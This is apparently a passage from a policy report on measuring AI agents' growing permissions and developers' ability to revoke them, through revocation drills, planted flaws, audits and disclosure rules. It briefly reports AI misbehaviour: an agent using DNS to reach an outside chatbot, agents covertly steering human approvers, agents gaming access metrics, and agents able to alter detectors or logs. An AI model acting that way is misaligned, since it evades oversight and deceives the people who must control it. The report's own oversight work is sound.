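If the workload view is right, the same kind of task should need about as much access as before, and reviewers should catch as many errors as they used to. If the precautionary view is right, detection should get worse as agents gain unsupervised authority of any kind. If the monitoring view is right, detection should get worse mainly where agents can change detectors, logs or approval rules.

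A developer can look for these patterns by planting harmless flaws in agents' work across different teams. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of these flaws that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no AI developer has published a comparable test of the people who review what its monitors flag. They also warn that reviewers who suspect a test probably do better than usual. Their report comes from Apollo Research, which has tested automated monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI and so may benefit if such tests become standard.

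Real defects are a second kind of evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest recording what share of agents' output proves defective, how much human review it had received, and how long each defect took to find. A steady defect rate alongside growing access would support the workload view. But the recorded rate also falls when people stop looking carefully, so a developer needs the planted flaws to interpret it.

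Response times can show where oversight is falling behind. *Who Can Say No?* recommends publishing both how long it takes to build something and how long it takes to check it. Pistillo and colleagues divide the response to a problem into the time until a monitor flags it, the time from the flag to a person's review, and the time from the review to a fix. They cite an OpenAI incident in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. Nearly 90% of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

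Evidence of this kind may not persuade everyone. Toner and colleagues found that experts who disagree about how far AI research will be automated also make different assumptions about how that research works, and that new data might not resolve the dispute. Similarly, a year of good behaviour won't reassure someone who suspects agents of hiding their aims.

### Six candidate signals

When weighted grants grow faster than tasks, agents may be getting more access for the same work, or the work may have become harder. For example, an agent that used to report failed runs and now repairs them needs write access. To find out which, the developer can compare the access of roles that did the same task in an earlier and a later period. If a role had two read permissions for summarising a repository's issues in January and has nine permissions for the same job in June, harder work doesn't explain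 the increase.

Fast growth lowers the **revocation ratio** because many new grants aren't yet due for removal. To check whether growth explains a fall, the developer can look only at grants whose purpose has ended. Suppose the projects that closed last quarter had 100 grants between them. If staff have removed 90, the clean-up is working, whatever the overall ratio. If they have removed only 40, growth doesn't explain why the other 60 remain.

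A rising standing share, meaning the share of grants without end dates, may mean that agents have moved from trials to continuous service. An agent that watches training runs day and night needs continuous read access, and two-hour leases would only create renewals. The developer can check by sampling grants without end dates and comparing the hours agents held them with the hours they used them.

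An increase in agents' write access to monitoring systems may only mean that the developer is monitoring more, since agents that run evaluations need write access to save the results. A check should separate permission to add records from permission to change or delete them. A tester can then use a role's credentials to raise the threshold of a dummy detector and see whether anyone outside the role's team notices. If nobody does, even one role with this access is a problem.

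**When agents approve other agents' permissions**, no person makes the decision, but a person may not have reviewed the requests carefully. In Anthropic's test, an automated classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Human control might even improve if agents use a policy that people wrote to decide requests for minor permissions. The developer can test this by planting requests that the policy forbids and counting how many the agents refuse. The developer should also find out who can change the policy, and whether the approving agent runs on the same model as the agents it approves.

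Requiring a person's final approval doesn't keep humans in control if agents shape the choice. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their agent was covertly promoting 86% of the time. They don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agents' influence is unclear. They suggest planting flawed proposals and counting how many the human approvers override. They also want companies to list the decisions they will never delegate, such as whether to weaken the oversight of agents.

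Access that people can't withdraw without stopping essential work doesn't by itself show that they have lost control. Useful tools often become hard to do without, and a company that couldn't operate for a day without its database still controls the database. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses dependence to define one of its thresholds, under which agents automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering once doing without them would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. This measures how useful the agents are. A developer could cross the threshold and still be able to switch them off with a loss of productivity it would accept. The most direct way to check whether it can is to switch some of them off.

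### Revocation drills

In a revocation drill, a developer withdraws a role's access on a schedule and records how long the withdrawal takes and what work is lost. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on running large computer systems, describes a similar practice. The company introduced planned outages of Chubby, an internal service, because it was so dependable that users relied on it too heavily and assumed it would always be available.

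A drill for an agent role could work as follows:

1. List the role's essential work, and decide who will take it over and when the drill will end.
2. Withdraw the role's grants, disable its credentials and close its sessions.
3. Keep trying the old credentials, sessions and queued jobs, and record the last success.
4. Have people or a backup system take over the essential work, and record when they are doing it adequately.
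5. Reverse a dummy change that the role made before the drill.
6. Count the work lost or delayed, then restore only the permissions that someone can justify.

The fifth step is needed because stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work well on agents. The sixth step turns the drill into an access review, in which a permission stays off if nobody misses it and nobody can explain it. The developer would have to make an exception for permissions that owners keep for rare emergencies.

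An increase in takeover time is a stronger sign of lost human control than an increase in lost work. If a four-hour drill leads to 100 engineer-hours of lost work, up from 10 last year, the agents have become more useful. But if people need five hours to take over, up from 40 minutes last year, they have become less able to manage without the agents.

A drill can do damage, for example by interrupting an agent halfway through a change. The developer should begin with minor roles, and shouldn't withdraw a monitoring agent's access unless another monitor is already working. It can announce the first few drills in full. After that, it should tell staff only which week to expect one, because a team that knows the hour can finish urgent work beforehand and make the loss of access seem less disruptive than it would normally be. The agents should get no warning, because they wouldn't get any in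 an emergency shutdown.

### The hypothetical developer's two quarters

The hypothetical developer's figures worsened on nearly every measure between quarter 1 and quarter 2. The share of new grants that included write access to monitoring systems rose from 2% (6 of 300) to 5% (21 of 420). The developer runs the checks and holds a drill each quarter on the role that sorts training-run alerts.

| Measure | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Result of the check |
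|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted grants added | 456 | 804 | Roles doing the same tasks have 10% more access |
| Revocation ratio | 0.80 | 0.50 | Staff removed 55 of 100 grants from closed projects |
| Standing share | 50% | 69% | 15 of 50 sampled grants serve agents that run continuously |
| New grants with write access to monitoring | 6 | 21 | 12 came from one decision and only allow adding records |
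| Grants approved by agents | 0 | 90 | All were read permissions, and agents refused 18 of 20 planted requests |
| Takeover time in the drill | 40 minutes | 5 hours | The staff who knew the work had changed teams |

The first three results are good evidence of privilege creep. Agents have more access for the same work, staff left 45 grants in place after their projects closed, and 35 of the 50 sampled standing grants have no obvious reason to be permanent. But none of this shows that people have lost the ability to revoke the access.

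The share of new grants that allow changes to monitoring systems rose from 2% in quarter 1 to 5%. Twelve of these grants came from a single decision. Without them, the share would be 9 of 408, or 2.2%, so most of the increase seems to come from extra monitoring. However, four of the other nine grants let agents change what the logs record. Someone should examine each of those four, because one harmful grant is dangerous even if the percentage is normal.

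The drill provides the clearest sign of lost control. The developer kept the right to switch off the alert-sorting agents, but when it did so in the quarter 2 drill, nobody sorted alerts properly for five hours. This is one drill on one role, so the developer should repeat it and test other roles. The remedy is fairly easy, since the developer can train two people to do the work and hold another drill the next month.

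### Two developers with opposite trends

Suppose two other developers, A and B, each begin the year with 1,000 grants.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Grants at the end of the year | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Who approves new grants | People | Agents |
| Planted bad requests refused | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Time until old access stopped working in a drill | 4 minutes | 3 hours |
| Essential work during the drill | People took over in 30 minutes | Managers abandoned the drill |

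A's staff can still refuse a request, stop an agent and take over its work, although A would seem to have the problem if judged by the number of grants. But its agents can do more damage than they could a year ago, and its approvers have twice as much access to keep track of, so A should keep testing the approvers with planted requests.

B's approving agents did slightly better than A's people on the planted requests, although a difference of 2 in 20 could easily be chance. B's weakness is that nobody can overrule those agents in practice. When managers tried to withdraw the approving agents' access, other agents couldn't get the permissions they needed, and essential work stopped. If a model update made the approving agents careless, B might notice within an hour but still be unable to do much about it.

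According to *Who Can Say No?*, control requires a person who can notice a serious problem, object to the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what it did. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. By that standard, B has lost more control than A, even though B added no grants.

### Baselines, control limits and small counts

Quarterly counts vary by chance, so a developer needs a baseline of normal variation before it treats a change as a signal. One common method is to set a control limit, which for counts of rare, independent events is:

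- Upper control limit = average count + 3 × √(average count)

If a developer averaged six new grants with write access to monitoring per quarter over two years, the limit would be 6 + 3 × 2.45, or about 13. The count would exceed 13 by chance in about 4 quarters in 1,000. The hypothetical developer added 40% more grants of all kinds in quarter 2, so it is fairer to raise the expected count to 8.4, which raises the limit to about 17. The developer's count of 21 is still above the higher limit.

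However, the hypothetical developer has only one earlier quarter to compare with. A single count of 6 is compatible with a long-run average from about 2 to 13. If that average were 13, growth in grants would raise the expected count to about 18, and a count of 21 would not be unusual. The formula also assumes that each grant is a separate decision, but 12 of the grants came from a single decision.

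Tracking more measures produces more false alarms. If the developer followed six measures for each of its 50 roles, it would have 300 series. If each series had a 0.4% chance of a false alarm each quarter, the developer would get about one false alarm a quarter. At 5%, it would get about 15. Staff who investigated 15 false alarms every quarter would probably stop investigating alarms carefully.

Some permissions are too dangerous for statistics to be useful. The hypothetical developer forbids agents to delete logs or change access rules, so granting an agent either permission even once triggers an alarm.

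Access can jump when a developer introduces a new model, because staff may quickly give a more capable agent harder work and more permissions. The developer should mark the date on its charts and calculate a new baseline afterwards, but keep the old one for comparison. If each of four new models increased access by 20% and the developer reset its baseline every time, access would more than double without setting off an alarm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends reassessing permissions at set intervals and whenever the risks change, and the arrival of a new model is a good time to do so.

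A baseline also doesn't show what level is acceptable. Google advises against basing a target on current performance. If the hypothetical developer used its standing share of 69% as the baseline, a steady 69% would never raise an alarm, even though most of that access may be unnecessary.

### Why many measures give late warnings

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, so there may be much less opportunity to intervene by the time a trend looks worrying. Toner and colleagues say the same about signs from inside AI companies.

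Several measures of access lag behind the changes they track. The overdue share rises only after end dates have passed, and the revocation ratio may not fall until months after staff stop cleaning up access. Requests for wider access and proposals to drop an approval step give earlier warning because they precede the change. Longer takeover times in drills can also give early warning, since they show that people are losing a skill before an emergency requires it.

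Averages can hide the most important step. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last task that depends on people could speed up AI progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. Similarly, if the hypothetical developer let an agent take over the last human approval step for its access rules, its register would grow only from 1,270 grants to 1,271.

### Proposed thresholds

The hypothetical developer could adopt the following limits.

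| Measure | Proposed limit | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Roles that can delete logs or change access rules | 0 | Suspend the role the same day |
| New grants with write access to monitoring | The control limit, after eight quarters of data | Examine every new grant |
| Grants removed after a project closes | 90% within 30 days | Pause new grants to that team |
| Time until old access stops working in a drill | 10 minutes | Fix the delay before issuing more temporary access |
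| Takeover time for essential work in a drill | 1 hour | Train staff and repeat the drill within a month |

These limits are all proposals, and their numbers are matters of judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their own thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Nobody seems to have validated these limits, or any other threshold for agents' permissions, against an actual loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on AI behaviour. Existing studies describe warning signs such as sabotage and deception, but don't settle which combination would mean that a system is approaching loss of control rather than failing one particular test.

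A developer that has had a serious incident could begin to test its limits by calculating the measures for the months before it and for similar months without one. If the limits would have triggered an alarm in both periods, they are no use as a warning. Pistillo and colleagues describe the incidents of 2026 as the first real cases of "bounded" loss of control, meaning serious but containable. A handful of cases would be too few to set a precise threshold, and they might not resemble a loss of control that people couldn't contain.

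In the meantime, a breach should start an investigation, but no one should assume that control has been lost. Google suggests setting as few targets as possible and starting with loose ones that can be tightened later. That advice suits the time limits, but the ban on deleting logs should be strict from the start.

### Gaming the measures

Once a limit affects budgets or promotions, staff have a reason to improve the figure without reducing access. The easiest way is to merge many narrow grants into one broad one, which lowers the count even if agents end up with more access. A team can also inflate its revocation ratio by adding harmless grants and removing them a week later.

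Other methods are harder to spot. A team could let its agents borrow employees' credentials, so that the agents' own grants fall while their effective authority stays the same. It could remove surplus access on the last day of the quarter and restore it the next morning. It could also hold drills only on roles nobody depends on.

An agent can game a metric without intending to deceive. If an engineer asks it to bring the number of grants below 1,000, it might merge them because that satisfies the instruction.

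The developer can make the metrics harder to game by reporting effective authority alongside the number of grants, since merging grants lowers the count but not the authority. It can also average access over every day of the quarter, exclude grants that lasted less than a month from the revocation ratio, and set its definitions before it sees the results. Someone outside the team should choose the role and date of each drill at random. Drills are harder to game than counts because merging entries in a register won't stop an old credential from working.

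## Reporting the measures and letting outsiders check them

The hypothetical developer's own staff decided what counts as a grant, ran the drills and recorded the results, and the company benefits if the figures look good. Regulators, customers and the public can rely on these figures only if the developer publishes them and someone independent can check them.

### What developers have published

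Much of what AI developers have published about their agents' access describes rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights, and that holders of privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour. *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's guide for security chiefs, describes giving some agents, such as one that responds to security incidents, single-purpose accounts with the least privilege they need. These rules are sensible, but readers can't tell from them how many exceptions a company has made.

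OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had missed, then restored limited access with more monitoring. A month later, the company said it was tightening permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Chan and colleagues summarise, recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. That standard is for protecting models and does not specify what the company's own agents can access.

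Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, comes close to giving a measure of standing access. It states that fewer accounts, whether they belong to people or to software, now have standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. It doesn't state how many accounts had this access before or after the change, or how many belonged to agents. A cut from 500 accounts to either 450 or 5 would fit the description.

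Access to other systems has grown. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. A developer can restrict access to its weights while giving agents more power elsewhere, so an outsider would need counts for each system to see the overall trend.

None of these statements includes a rate of new grants, a standing share, a number of overdue grants or the result of an access review. Anthropic has, however, published a result from reviewing its training environments. When it froze changes to them for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks. It would be no harder for Anthropic to publish an equivalent figure for permissions.

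Anthropic's monitoring figures from different dates also show how difficult it is to read a trend from separate reports. In February, its automated supervisor produced about 10,000 alerts a week, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts, or 0.2% of that number. In the September figures described earlier, about 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts a week reached a person, or 0.05%. The second percentage is three-quarters lower, but the two may measure different things, because in February the researcher also read summaries of the alerts that remained after filtering, and Anthropic later extended its monitoring to more kinds of agent use.

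Readers also need to know which agents the monitoring misses. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a commentary on the blog rud.is, points out that all of those incidents happened in an area where Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of activity. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version of its report to keep them out of search engines and training data. The commentary calls this reasonable but still a gap in transparency.

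### METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research

In spring 2026, METR checked one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. The argument was about the model's capabilities rather than the permissions of Anthropic's agents, but the review is still a useful example of how much an outsider can verify.

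Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It also gave METR an unpublished supplement. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI progress, the survey questions and details of follow-up with participants. METR could also ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel.

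This access let METR find problems that the published summary did not show. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of them had never answered the question directly.

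METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not read them to check whether Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees, though it had no reason to think this had happened. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this. It agreed largely because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any such field.

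METR wrote two versions of the review. The first assesses the report as METR received it, and the second assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first. Both versions include an appendix on the differences between them, so readers of either can see what METR expected Anthropic to correct.

Anthropic redacted nothing from either version, but it had the right to veto publication. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information. The section that METR reviewed contained no redacted passages for it to comment on, but Anthropic had relied on unpublished evidence, and METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

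In an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR (2026) saw an unredacted copy and commented on the redactions. Anthropic says in another risk report that it redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the public benefit of publishing it, and that it asks reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. This is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't cover information that a developer leaves out of the report entirely, such as a list of its overdue grants.

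METR's review also took about nine weeks, from 6 March to publication on 8 May. At that pace, a check of the hypothetical developer's quarter 1 figures would appear two-thirds of the way through quarter 2. The review didn't cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

### The disclosure problem

Detailed permission lists are useful to attackers. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of these lists as moderate to high because they could reveal a company's security practices and weaknesses. If the hypothetical developer published the names of the roles that can edit a detector, attackers would know which roles to compromise. Publishing a list of its 60 overdue grants would be worse, because each entry describes access that still works but that nobody is supposed to be using.

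Chan and colleagues suggest that general statements, such as whether AI systems can change production code on their own, would be less sensitive to disclose. But such a statement would stay the same if the number of roles with that permission grew from 12 to 40.

The other difficulty is that companies would collect most of this data about themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate how much it has automated, for fear that the government would intervene. They propose that independent organisations corroborate the figures or collect the data themselves using a standard method. Those organisations would need to see the details that a company has most reason to keep private.

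Part of the conflict goes away with time. Once the developer has removed an overdue grant and disabled its credential, publishing that the grant existed is much less useful to an attacker. The developer could therefore publish the total immediately and the causes a quarter later, after fixing them.

### Who should see which figures

A public summary lets the most people compare a company with its past and its competitors. It can safely include totals, ratios and drill times, but readers have to trust the figures.

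A confidential report to a government can give more detail, down to individual roles if necessary. But the company still writes the report, and officials need the expertise to notice what is missing. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting. The metrics they consider most promising for these reports include AI's use in high-stakes decisions and incidents of subversion, but not permission lists.

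Governments could also publish industry-wide aggregates, but these conceal individual companies' figures poorly when only a few companies report. If three developers report a combined 300 overdue grants, any two of them can pool their figures and work out the third's. Aggregates can also hide the company with the most serious problem. If four developers have overdue shares of 5%, 5%, 5% and 45%, the simple average is 15%, which makes one company's serious problem look like a moderate problem across the industry.

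Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period. They can query the register themselves, choose which grants to examine and be present when a drill fails. They are less independent if the company pays them, can end their access or can veto their conclusions, because it then has considerable influence over what the public learns.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic the following month suggests some progress on publication rights. In the spring, Anthropic could veto METR's whole review. By October, METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could therefore disagree with the company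 in public, but readers would have had trouble judging who was right.

Outside reviews also depend on someone requesting them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August risk report but had not done so. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had not given them information they had requested about its models' cybersecurity incidents, and asked whether it would publish METR's findings on those incidents in full.

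The best arrangement is probably for the developer to publish permission totals every quarter and for an embedded evaluator to check them against the underlying records. The evaluator would publish an opinion on whether the totals are accurate, and could report serious weaknesses to the government in confidence.

### A minimum report

An outsider needs enough figures to recalculate the main ratios and notice inconsistencies. The hypothetical developer could publish the following table.

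| Item | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent roles at the end | 40 | 50 |
| Active grants at the end | 1,060 | 1,270 |
| Grants added: read, write, administrative | 240, 54, 6 | 300, 96, 24 |
| Grants added that allow changes to monitoring systems | 6 | 21 |
| Grants added, by approver: people, agents | 300, 0 | 330, 90 |
| Grants removed | 240 | 210 |
| Active grants without an end date | 530 | 870 |
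| Overdue grants that still work | not measured | 60 of 400 |
| Takeover time in the revocation drill | 40 minutes | 5 hours |

A reader can confirm that 1,060 + 420 − 210 = 1,270, calculate the revocation ratio of 0.50 and see that agents approved 21% of the new grants. The table doesn't name any role, credential or detector. Writing "Not measured" is more useful than leaving a blank, which a reader might take to mean zero.

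The developer should also publish a page of notes with the figures, defining a grant and explaining how it treats temporary access, groups, new versions of a role and agents that act under an employee's identity. It should list the systems that the register leaves out, since a total that covers the code repositories but not the training clusters could fall while agents' access rose. It should also report how many roles can take each of its most important actions, directly or indirectly.

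For drills, the notes should state how many the developer planned, how many it finished and who chose the roles. If the developer held four drills and abandoned one because essential work had stopped, the average takeover time for the other three would omit the most important result.

When the developer changes a measure's definition, it should calculate the measure under both the old and new definitions for at least one quarter. Suppose it starts counting classes of operation instead of individual tools, and its total falls from 1,270 to 400. If it publishes both figures for the same quarter, readers can see that the whole drop comes from the change of method.

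### Tracing a sample of grants

An auditor can check the table by following individual grants from request to removal. The auditor first settles the list of grants by choosing a past date, obtaining the register as it stood then, and separately exporting the permissions from the access systems. If the developer learned the date in advance, staff could correct any problems the day before.

The most powerful grants are few enough to examine in full. In quarter 2, the developer added 24 administrative grants and 21 that allow changes to monitoring systems. If none fall into both groups, that makes 45. The auditor draws a random sample of 60 from the other 375 and, for each grant, checks that:

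1. a request exists from before the access began, with a reason that fits the role's purpose
2. the approver had the authority to approve it, and was a person if the register says so
3. the access system gives the role the same scope as the register, and no more
4. the logs contain no use of the permission before the grant began or after it ended
5. someone reviewed the grant when a review was due, and can explain the decision
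6. if the grant has ended, the credentials issued under it have stopped working

The log watcher's permission to edit configurations would pass the first four checks, because an engineer requested it on 4 March for a good reason, the team lead approved it, and the access system limits it to one cluster. It would fail the fifth, because the project has ended and nobody can say why the role still needs the permission. The auditor should record this as a failure of the review rather than an error in the register, because the two need different remedies.

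If all 60 sampled grants pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 375 grants have a fault. If 6 fail, the best estimate of the fault rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%, or roughly 15 to 75 grants. The auditor should report the 45 powerful grants separately, because mixing them with the sample would give them far more weight than their share of the total.

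Sampling from the register can't find access that the register leaves out, so the auditor also picks live permissions from the access systems and looks for the matching register entries. The auditor uses a third sample, of perhaps 30 of the quarter's 210 removals, to test whether the access really ended. For old removals, this means searching the logs for successful requests after the recorded date.

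That makes 135 grants and removals to trace, plus the live permissions. At two hours each, the 135 alone would take one person nearly seven weeks, so a full audit is more realistic yearly than quarterly. The register should also list the auditor's own access, with an end date, because someone who can read every grant and credential record is an attractive target.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish how they approach "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" (quoted by Chan and colleagues), including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

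The Act doesn't mention agents' permissions, so a developer could meet the publication duty by describing its approval rules without counting any grants. The Act also sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, and most privilege creep falls far below that. The rule on redactions may be more useful to auditors. A developer may remove sensitive text from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the removal as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

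New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Incident reports come after a failure, whereas counting grants is meant to reveal the build-up of permissions beforehand. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. If these audits check developers against their own published frameworks, they will cover agents' permissions only where the frameworks already do.

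The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. None of these duties explicitly covers agents' permissions, but a provider would struggle to show that its cybersecurity was adequate without knowing which agents could read its models' weights.

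The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU duties is more specific, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its security measures include limiting access to unreleased model weights to the people and software that need it, and auditing that access at least every six months. Because agents are software, this amounts to a regular access review for agents that can reach the weights. It does not cover agents that can change a detector or delete a log.
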